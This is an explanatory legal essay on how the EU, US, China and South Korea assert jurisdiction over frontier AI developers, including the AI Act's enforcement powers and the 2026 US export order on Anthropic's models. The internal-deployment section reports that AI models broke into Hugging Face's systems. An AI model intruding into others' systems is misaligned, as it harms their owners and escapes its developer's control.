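# Frontier AI developers under several national regulators: extraterritorial law, the Brussels effect and regulatory arbitrage

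## The developers, the regulators and what jurisdiction means

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Most are based in the United States or China, but people use their models in nearly every country. Each developer therefore answers to its home government and to foreign governments wherever it has customers or its models have effects. Jurisdiction is a state's legal power over a person, company or event, and several states can have jurisdiction over the same developer at once.

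Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, dealt with two such governments in the summer of 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026), Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). On 2 August, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to fine Anthropic and to demand that it withdraw a model from the European market. Anthropic has announced that future Claude models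 will watermark their text to comply with EU law, Axios reported in *Europe's AI Act gets real*.

### Making rules, deciding cases and enforcing

International lawyers split jurisdiction into three powers. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) takes their definitions from the Restatement (Fourth), the American Law Institute's 2018 summary of American foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make law for persons, property or conduct, as when a parliament requires developers to report accidents. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to apply that law, mainly through courts and tribunals, as when a court finds a developer in breach. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel people to comply, as when an official seizes the developer's bank account.

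A state's power to enforce rules is much more limited than its power to make them. To make a rule, a state needs what the Restatement calls a "genuine connection" to the thing it regulates, and several states may have one. Oxman (2007) explains in the encyclopedia entry *Jurisdiction of States* that no state may send its agents to arrest a person, restrain property or perform any other governmental act on foreign soil without the consent of the state there. So legislators in Brussels can lawfully impose duties on a laboratory in San Francisco, but European officials may not enter it and copy its files without US consent.

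In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU's AI Act and gave the Commission's AI Office new powers to inspect certain AI systems. Its officials may enter a company's premises, examine data on any medium, question staff and seal rooms, but only at premises "located in the Union". The duties they would be checking are not limited in this way. If a company keeps its researchers and servers in California and only a sales team in Dublin, officials can use these powers only at the Dublin office.

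States can get around this indirectly by collecting fines from assets at home, asking the other government for help, or shutting the company out of their market. In 2000 a French court ordered the American company Yahoo to take steps to prevent sales of Nazi merchandise through its auction service, even though the servers were in the United States and the service was aimed mainly at users there. The court could issue that order even though France had no power over the servers. Oxman adds that the powers are harder to separate in practice than in theory, because a new statute carries a threat of enforcement and can provoke diplomatic protests before anyone applies it.

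### The usual grounds for making rules

Lawyers recognise a few connections as sufficient for jurisdiction. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* (1987), the predecessor of the work Ryngaert discusses, lists four that matter here.

States most often base jurisdiction on territory. A state may regulate people, things and conduct inside its borders, including conduct that happens only partly there, if that part is substantial. The AI Act's rules for models rest largely on this basis. The European Commission's guidance explains that they apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. The rules can therefore apply to a model trained in Texas if its developer offers it to customers in the EU.

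Nationality lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies at home and abroad. A developer incorporated in the United States remains subject to American law when it sells to a bank in Singapore. Some states determine a company's nationality by its place of incorporation and others by its seat, and for some purposes a state may use the location of its controlling owners. Two governments can therefore treat the same laboratory as their own if it has a parent in one country and a subsidiary in the other.

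Under the effects doctrine, a state may regulate conduct abroad that has a "substantial effect within its territory", in the wording of the 2018 Restatement reproduced in H2O's *Territorial Principle*. The AI Act also covers foreign providers when only their system's output enters the EU, such as a recruitment firm outside Europe that runs an AI system on its own servers and sends the resulting rankings to an employer in Spain. The effects doctrine is the most disputed of the grounds for jurisdiction. Oxman notes that physical injury usually happens in one place, while economic activity and information can have effects in many states at once, and each of them may then claim the right to regulate.

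The protective principle lets a state apply its law to conduct abroad by foreigners that threatens its security or basic governmental functions. The standard examples are counterfeiting a country's currency and forging its official documents. If a foreigner used an AI model to produce fake German passports, Germany could make that a crime under its own law, even if neither the forger nor the computer was ever in Germany.

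These grounds can overlap, and general international law has no settled method for ranking them. The 1987 Restatement proposed a rule that a state must not regulate where doing so would be unreasonable, given the interests of the other states involved. It treated this rule as binding international law, but the 2018 edition reduced it to a principle that American courts use when they interpret American statutes. Ryngaert agrees that too few states follow the rule for it to count as customary international law, though he argues that broader principles, such as proportionality and non-intervention, still call for some restraint. A developer can therefore seldom escape one regulator by showing that another has a better claim. The same has been true of large mergers for decades. A deal that affects both the American and European markets will probably face scrutiny from both sets of competition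 authorities, and either may object.

### Market access and home country

The legal grounds for jurisdiction determine whether a state may make a rule, but how much a developer fears the rule depends on what the state can take away from the developer.

Market-access jurisdiction is the power a country has over a foreign company because the company wants to sell or operate there. The larger the market, the stronger this power. A country of two million people has the same legal right as the EU to regulate the models sold there, but a developer loses far less by leaving. Leaving is also fairly easy, since a developer can geofence its product, restricting it to users in certain places. Most or all of the country's residents then lose access to the model, and the regulator loses much of its influence over how the developer builds it.

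Home-country jurisdiction is a country's power over a company based there. The country's courts and police can reach the company's staff, offices and usually its executives, and the company cannot leave without moving all of them. The June order to Anthropic is the clearest case so far. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the US National Security Council and State Department, describes the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The controls affected users worldwide because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, whereas a model that the EU forces off its market can stay on sale in Tokyo and New York.

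### What four governments can require

The *United States* is home to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so its powers matter even where it has few rules specific to AI. Congress has passed no general statute on frontier models. The federal government instead relies on export-control law, which the Commerce Department administers, and on general powers such as the Federal Trade Commission's authority over deceptive business practices. *The New Rules of AI* (2025), a survey by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a federal policy that leans towards deregulation. It also describes duties under state laws, including California's AI transparency law and Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act.

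*China* regulates AI services when companies offer them to the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to people in mainland China. Providers whose services can sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. All providers must keep prohibited political content out of their outputs. Since September 2025, separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content. The Export Control Law of 2020 also gives China control over technology that developers based there send abroad.

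The *United Kingdom* has the lightest regime of the four for frontier models. It has no statute aimed at them, and Morgan Lewis calls its approach "compliance-lite" relative to the EU's. Developers must still obey general laws, chiefly the UK's version of European data protection law and the Online Safety Act 2023. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and cannot compel them to hand a model over.

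The *European Union* has the most detailed rules, but it has few developers of its own, and its only leverage over the rest is access to its market. Its main instrument is the AI Act of 2024, which has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can perform many different tasks. Providers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the serious risks their models pose. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to meet these duties, and most of the relevant providers have signed it.

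### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The duties for models have applied since 2 August 2025, but until 2 August 2026 the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, now has four powers, each with its own article in the Act.

The Commission's mildest power under the EU AI Act is to request information under Article 91. It may ask for the documentation that the Act requires a provider to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers.

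If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and may request access to the model through an API (the interface other software uses to access the model) or by other technical means, including source code.

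Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its obligations, or that it reduce a risk where an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It may also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider can avoid these requests by offering commitments, which the Commission may then make legally binding.

Under Article 101 the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives false information, refuses access to a model or fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The percentage limit applies once turnover exceeds 500 million euros, so a developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros could face a fine of up to 600 million. The provider has a right to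 be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission can use all four powers without sending officials to the developer's premises, which suits a regulator whose targets are mostly overseas. The developer must supply the documents and provide the access itself. If it refuses, the Commission can fine it based on its worldwide sales or exclude it from the market.

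The Office's first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues", according to the Commission's explanation of its enforcement powers over the most advanced models. It reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue falls short, and by late August it had not taken action against any company. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes three ways the Office can get information beyond developers' own accounts: a public complaints tool, a procedure for companies that build products on someone else's model, and a confidential line for whistleblowers.

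The July 2026 amendments extended the AI Office's remit beyond models to some of the products built on them. The Act calls a chatbot an AI system and the trained network inside it a model. Where one company makes both, the Office now supervises both, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. For these systems, the Office may carry out inspections and impose daily penalties on a company that resists. National authorities supervise most other systems, and many were slow to prepare. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their single point of contact for this work, although the deadline was August 2025.

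### Three EU laws that are easy to confuse

When an AI product reaches Europe late, the cause is often one of two laws that have little to do with the safety of AI models, although people tend to blame the AI Act.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs the use of information about identifiable people. In particular, a frontier developer needs a legal basis to train a model on Europeans' posts or photographs and to store what users type into a chatbot. National data protection authorities enforce the regulation, and for many American technology companies the lead authority is Ireland's, because their European headquarters are there.

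The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law. It binds only "gatekeepers", large companies such as Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta that the Commission has designated because businesses depend on their platforms to reach customers. A developer with no designated platform has no gatekeeper duties. Gatekeepers must, among other things, let rivals' products work with their operating systems and refrain from favouring their own services. An AI assistant built deep into a phone can raise questions under both duties, however safe its model is.

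| | AI Act (rules for models) | GDPR | Digital Markets Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Documentation, copyright and systemic risk | Personal data | Power of dominant platforms |
| Who must comply | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Anyone who handles personal data within its scope | Designated gatekeepers |
| Who enforces | AI Office | National data protection authorities | European Commission |
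| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million | 10% of worldwide turnover, 20% for repeated breaches |

Dates help to separate the AI Act, the GDPR and the DMA as possible reasons for holding back a product. The AI Act's duties for models did not apply before August 2025, so a company that held a product back in 2024 may have been worried about future duties, but not current ones. The GDPR and the DMA were already in force.

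In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR to narrow the definition of personal data and make it easier to train models on such data. The proposals were in the same package as the AI Act amendments, but lawmakers handled them separately, and they were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### The AI Act's timetable after the 2026 amendments

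The Act applies in stages, and the July amendments changed the dates of several. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except the deadline for older models, which comes from the Commission's answers to common questions.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first bans on certain uses of AI |
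| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement powers over those providers; transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking the output of systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties extend to models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
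| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in areas such as education, employment and border control |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The long postponements concern high-risk systems. The rules for the first group were delayed sixteen months from August 2026, and those for regulated products twelve months from August 2027. The EU said it postponed them because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late, as were the national authorities. The dates for general-purpose models did not change. A frontier developer that sells only access to its models therefore gained almost nothing from the delay, while one that also sells, say, a tool for screening job applicants has until December 2027 to make that tool comply.

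## When a country's AI law binds a developer based elsewhere

The EU, China and South Korea use different tests for whether their AI laws cover a company. The EU's rules depend mainly on whether a model or system has entered its market. China's depend on whether the public in mainland China can use a service, and South Korea's on whether an activity affects Korean users or the Korean market.

### The EU: entry into the market and use of output

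Under Article 2, the EU Artificial Intelligence Act applies to providers that place a model on the Union market, foreign companies whose system's output "is used in the Union", and deployers (organisations that use an AI system under their own authority) that are established or located in the EU. The amendments of July 2026 changed other parts of Article 2 but not these conditions.

The output trigger covers AI systems, such as chatbots, but not the models inside them. A laboratory takes on the Act's duties for models when the model itself is on the EU market, not merely when someone in an office in Lisbon reads a report that the model generated.

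A model can enter the EU market without being sold. The AI Act defines placing on the market as the first supply of a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) list examples, including access through an API, a download from a public repository, a mobile app and a copy installed on a customer's own servers.

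A developer that sells only outside the EU can still fall under the EU's AI law. Suppose an American laboratory licenses a model to a Canadian software company, which builds it into a product sold in Germany. The European Commission would treat the American laboratory as the provider of a model on the EU market, unless the laboratory's terms had excluded distribution and use there "in a clear and unequivocal way". If they had, the Canadian company would become the model's provider.

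These guidelines are not binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A developer that reads the Act differently should expect to defend its reading in court.

The Act's copyright duty extends to training that took place abroad. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of data mining. Recital 106 adds that this applies regardless of where the copying for training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage in the EU by using lower standards elsewhere. (A recital is an explanatory statement at the start of an EU law. It guides interpretation but creates no duties of its own.)

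Copyright is normally territorial, so American law governs copying on a server in Nevada. The recital makes a copyright policy a condition of selling the finished model in Europe, but it does not turn the copying in Nevada into an infringement there. A laboratory could therefore train a model lawfully in Nevada and still breach the AI Act by ignoring the opt-outs of European newspapers.

### The authorised representative

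Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative established in the EU before it places a model on the market there. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the required documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and gives the AI Office information on request. The Office may deal with the representative in addition to, or instead of, the provider. A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaching its obligations must end the arrangement and tell the Office why.

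This gives the AI Office a contact in Europe who must respond to its correspondence. The fines in Article 101 apply to the provider, not to this contact.

### China: services offered to the public

Article 2 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* covers the use of generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China, according to the English translation in AGORA, a public collection of AI laws. The law firm CMS notes that the definition of a provider includes companies that offer their services through an API. The measures do not apply to research, or to uses that the public in China cannot access. Bird & Bird's *What You Need to Know About China's New Generative AI Measures* explains that a foreign company serving only users outside China does not need to comply.

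Shortly before China adopted its generative AI measures in July 2023, the drafters removed a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about 13,900 dollars) and added an article on services that reach the Chinese public from outside the mainland (Library of Congress, 2023). If such a service breaks Chinese law, the national cyberspace authority is to have the relevant organisations take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking. The measures do not require a foreign provider to appoint a representative, and the authority can have a service blocked without contacting the company behind it.

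### South Korea: effects on users or the market

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, advises US companies to check that they comply before launching in Korea.

South Korea's Act applies to activities abroad that affect the domestic market or users, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. This writes a broad form of the effects doctrine into statute, since the text requires only an effect, not the substantial effect that American law requires. The main limit is that the Act binds only "AI business operators", which IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* defines as entities engaged in business related to the AI industry. Official guidance fills in much of the detail, but it is not binding and the ministry may revise it.

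A foreign operator with no address in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of the decree's three thresholds: total annual revenue above 1 trillion won (roughly 700 million dollars), revenue from AI services above 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily users in Korea. The law treats the representative's violations as the foreign company's own, according to the legal guide publisher Chambers. The science ministry may investigate suspected violations and order a company to stop or correct them.

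Korea's special safety duties apply to fewer models than the EU's. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) puts the Korean threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic calculations used to train a model. Above that level, operators may have to run a risk management plan throughout the system's life and report the results to the ministry. The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk at 10²⁵, a tenth as much. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have the EU's extra duties but not Korea's.

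### Four cases

The table shows how the three sets of rules apply to the same four situations. In the columns for China and South Korea, the users or affected systems are in that country instead of the EU.

| Situation | EU | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US developer sells access to a model through an API | Duties for models apply | The measures apply if the service is open to the public | The Act applies |
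| A developer uploads open weights abroad and a local company downloads them | Duties for models apply, with exemptions below the systemic-risk level | Unclear, because a file is not obviously a service | The Act probably applies if the model affects local users |
| A local firm uses the output of a US system | Duties for systems apply | The measures do not apply if the output stays inside the firm | The Act applies if the output affects users or the market |
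| A model used only inside its developer affects local systems | Disputed | The measures do not apply | The wording could cover it |

The simplest case is an American company that sells EU customers access to its model through an API, because the Commission lists this as an example of placing a model on the market. The company must document the model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data and appoint a representative. If the model has systemic risk, the duties can start well before the first sale. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold. The Commission expects developers to estimate, before the main training run starts, how much computing power they will need, so the notification may be due before the model exists.

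A Chinese laboratory that uploads a model to a public repository open to European users has placed it on the EU market. The laboratory is the provider, even when somebody else hosts the repository. If the model has a free and open-source licence, the laboratory does not have to appoint an EU representative or prepare the technical documentation, unless the model has systemic risk. Even with these exemptions, it needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

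To qualify for the exemption for open-source models, the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A developer may check who its users are for security reasons, but not in a way that unfairly discriminates by country of origin. A laboratory that barred Europeans would probably not qualify, though if it barred them clearly, it might not be the provider in the EU at all.

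On the European Commission's reading, a French company that downloads a model's weights and modifies them becomes a provider if its changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 3 × 10²⁴. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so the company does not usually become a provider. If it does, its duties cover only the modification.

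The Act applies to companies outside Europe when the output of their AI systems is used there. Suppose a bank in Vienna hires an American firm to assess loan applicants, and the firm runs an AI system on servers in Ohio and sends back scores. The Act applies to the American firm as deployer and to the company that provided the system. The rules for high-risk systems would cover the scoring once they take effect in December 2027.

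The EU AI Act leaves some doubt about how much a company must know about where its system's output will be used. Article 2 applies where the output "is used" in the Union, while recital 22 speaks of output "intended to be used" there. Under the article's wording alone, a provider in Ohio could come under the Act because a customer forwarded a document generated by its system to Vienna without telling it. That provider would fall outside the Act under the recital's wording, which seems more workable.

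Whether the output trigger covers a frontier developer depends largely on what it sold to the American firm. If it sold a finished system, such as an assistant that scores applicants, it is the provider of a system whose output is used in the EU. If it sold only API access to a model, the firm that built the scoring tool is the provider, and the trigger does not cover the developer.

### A model used only inside its developer

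Frontier developers often use models internally before releasing them, and some models never leave the company. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites an estimate by the research group METR that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later reported that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

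That incident is the starting point for Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. Andrš argues that the AI Act may cover models that a company never releases, and that developers cannot assume otherwise. Pistillo examines the provisions on which this conclusion would have to rest. Put together, they make an argument with six premises:

1. The model is a general-purpose AI model. The Act's definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so staff must be putting this one to work, for instance on security reviews.
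2. Supply does not require a sale. The Act counts free supply in the course of a commercial activity, and other EU product law treats a company's use of goods in its own business as commercial.
3. Developers run their internal models as part of AI systems. A model needs software, computing power and permissions before it can do much, and the combination is a system.
4. When a company puts such a system into service, the model inside it counts as placed on the market. Recital 97 states this for a provider that builds its own model into its own system, and the Act's definition of putting into service includes supply "for own use in the Union".
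5. There is a link to the EU. Engineers in a Dublin office use the system, for example, or colleagues in California send them its output.
6. No exemption applies.

If all six premises hold, the developer has the same duties for the internal model as for one it sells. The argument depends mostly on the third and fourth premises. Pistillo finds this argument, based on the system, more persuasive than stretching "placing on the market" to include internal use.

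Recital 97 also has a sentence about internal use that both sides can cite. It states that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Both conditions must be met. A model that drafts the minutes of staff meetings would normally be outside the Act. A model that writes the code of a commercial chatbot may well be essential to a product, and one that screens the developer's job applicants affects their rights.

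The Commission's guidelines go further than the recital by treating internal uses outside this exclusion as covered. They list internal use that is essential to a product or service, or that affects the rights of people in the Union, as an example of placing a model on the market. But an internal use outside the exclusion does not automatically meet the trigger in Article 2, and nothing in the recital provides that it does.

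The best argument for the opposite reading is the wording of Article 2. The Act applies to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. This suggests that the legislators wanted internal use to count for systems but not for models. If internal use were a way of placing a model on the market, the two expressions would mean almost the same thing. A court could also refuse to use a recital to add what the article omits, because under EU case law recitals cannot override a law's articles.

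Pistillo replies that this reading would, oddly, apply the Act to internal systems built on narrow models while exempting those built on the most capable ones, which pose greater risks. That is a good argument about what the law should achieve, but the narrower interpretation seems to fit the text at least as well, and Pistillo also regards the question as open.

The research exemptions give developers limited help. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. If internal use counts as entering service, that exemption ends when staff start using the system. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems built and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development", so a general coding agent that also helps with experiments would not qualify.

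The Act does not define scientific research. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats small-scale work under controlled conditions more leniently than work aimed at developing products. By analogy, a model trained with a deliberate flaw so that researchers can study the flaw would be scientific, while a model that finds ways to train its successor more efficiently would be product-oriented. The analogy fails for large projects such as the particle accelerator at CERN, which is enormous but plainly scientific. The purpose of the work can also be hard to determine, because a basic discovery about how networks learn may be used in the next commercial model.

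Even on the broad reading, damage in Europe is not enough by itself to make the Act apply. If a developer's internal model in California broke into a server in Lyon, it would be strange to say that the server's owner, as the victim, "uses" the model's output. If the break-in affected people's rights, for example by exposing their personal data, the Commission's example of internal use would become relevant. Otherwise the Act would apply only if there were some other connection, such as the developer's staff in Dublin. By contrast, an intrusion that harmed Korean users would meet South Korea's effects test. French criminal law on hacking could apply in any case, but it covers the intrusion, not how the developer tests its models.

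Developers that also sell related models in the EU have less room to argue that an internal model is not on the EU market. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, from the start of that run. On this view, an internal research version that shares its pre-training with a public chatbot would be part of a model already on the market. This may cover many internal models, but not one that a developer trained separately and used only internally. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Act required a report of the Hugging Face incident but might not require reports of future incidents.

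California's SB 53 avoids the problem by expressly requiring large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models. A home government can easily write such a rule because it has jurisdiction over companies present in its territory. To regulate a developer based elsewhere, the EU has to identify something that entered its territory.

### When the developer has nothing in the country

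The GDPR and the AI Act both apply according to where a product or its effects end up, so they can cover a developer that the regulator has no practical way to punish. AI World's *Notable AI Research Papers* (2026) summarises work by the legal scholar Michal Czerniawski, who found that enforcing the GDPR outside the EU has been persistently difficult and expects similar trouble with the AI Act.

Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition service from photographs on the web, is the best-known example. The French data protection authority fined it 20 million euros in 2022 and added 5.2 million the next year because the company had not shown that it was complying. The Dutch authority fined it 30.5 million euros in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. Such a fine is difficult to collect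 in the United States because American courts need not enforce foreign judgments for fines or penalties, according to the 1987 Restatement of Foreign Relations Law.

The AI Act's fines have the same weakness against a developer with no European assets. A fine of three per cent of worldwide turnover is large, but the Commission could collect it only from money within its reach. Failing to appoint a representative would be a further breach, but the fine for that would be just as hard to collect. The International Bar Association's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader* notes that Korean penalties have a lower cap than the EU's. The maximum is 30 million won, about 20,000 dollars, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Korean industry has complained that the law's reach creates a competitive imbalance, and one would arise if the ministry could enforce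 its orders only against companies with offices in Korea.

Regulators can sometimes act on the connection between the developer and its users instead. China has the most direct method, because the state can have network operators block a foreign website without the developer's cooperation. Blocking protects the regulator's authority at home, but it gives the developer no reason to change a model it sells everywhere else. Under the AI Act, the Commission sends requests to restrict or withdraw a model to the provider, and it has to seek help from others if the provider refuses.

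A country can put pressure on a foreign developer through app stores. Apple and Google have staff, assets and customers in most large markets, so they have much more to lose than a small developer does. In the summer of 2023, shortly before China's generative AI measures took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred apps with ChatGPT-like features from its Chinese store. But removing an app does little to stop access through a website or an API, and businesses mostly use the API.

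Business customers are easier to reach. The AI Act binds deployers in the EU wherever their supplier is based, and a German company that builds a foreign model into its own product may be the provider of the resulting system. Such a company needs documentation from the model's developer to meet its own obligations, and has good reason to switch to another developer if it doesn't get it. Where the developer has clearly excluded the EU and the German company uses the model anyway, the Commission treats the German company as the model's provider, with all the duties that follow, so the regulator can fine a company based in the EU if those duties aren't met.

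This pressure works only on developers that want European customers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have offices and substantial sales in the EU, so a fine or an order to withdraw would be costly. A lab outside the EU that releases its model weights for free and earns nothing in Europe has little to lose. The AI Office could ask the repository hosting the weights to remove them, but anyone who already has a copy could keep running the model on their own servers.

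## Export orders by the developer's own government

A developer's home government can decide who abroad may use the developer's models. It usually does this through export controls, which require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign buyers.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs this system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. Until June 2026, BIS had applied these rules to AI almost entirely through controls on chips. The order to Anthropic was the first to control who could use a particular model.

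### From the order to the return of access

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work under the Project Glasswing programme.

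On 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers that night and kept its older models running.

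Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The controls on Fable 5 remained, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

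A third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. It went on coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5, so officials kept some influence over foreign access after the formal control had ended. (ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access later.)

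In return, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity and to help write standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific. Before it releases a model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will let officials test both the model and its safeguards. It will also tell them promptly about serious "jailbreaks" (techniques for getting past the safeguards) and give them computing power for testing and research.

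Early access of this kind was supposed to be voluntary. An executive order of 2 June had set up a framework for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release, and expressly created no licensing requirement. Anthropic had given the government a preview of Fable 5, but it made its larger promises while its best models were offline and only Commerce could allow them back online.

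### How using a model became an export

Lutnick's first letter was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company privately that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new regulation. BIS had sent such letters to the chip maker Nvidia about sales to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds cited in the letter. The first is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that allows BIS to require a licence when an item might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground fits the order badly, because Anthropic would have needed a licence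 even to serve a hospital in Norway.

The order covered foreigners inside the United States because of the rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, because people can carry knowledge home. The rule does not apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents. A Canadian engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa therefore lost access, while a Canadian colleague with a green card could legally have kept it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) observed that restricting foreign staff might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

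The most doubtful step was to treat the use of a model as a "release" of technology. A user of Fable 5 sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer back. The model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought BIS lacked this power.

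Commerce could answer that access gives away part of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this defence weak. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a model's answers a release.

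Rozenshtein suggests another basis. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers, such as working code for a cyberattack, might meet that definition. The user clearly receives the answer, so there is no doubt that it was released. But Lutnick's letter controlled the two models as a whole, so it also covered answers outside that definition, such as help for a foreigner with a tax form.

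The order therefore looks lawful for the weights and the employees who handle them, but open to challenge for ordinary users. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June to have the order struck down, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the courts had little time to rule on it. Anthropic had chosen to negotiate instead of suing.

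### The security dispute

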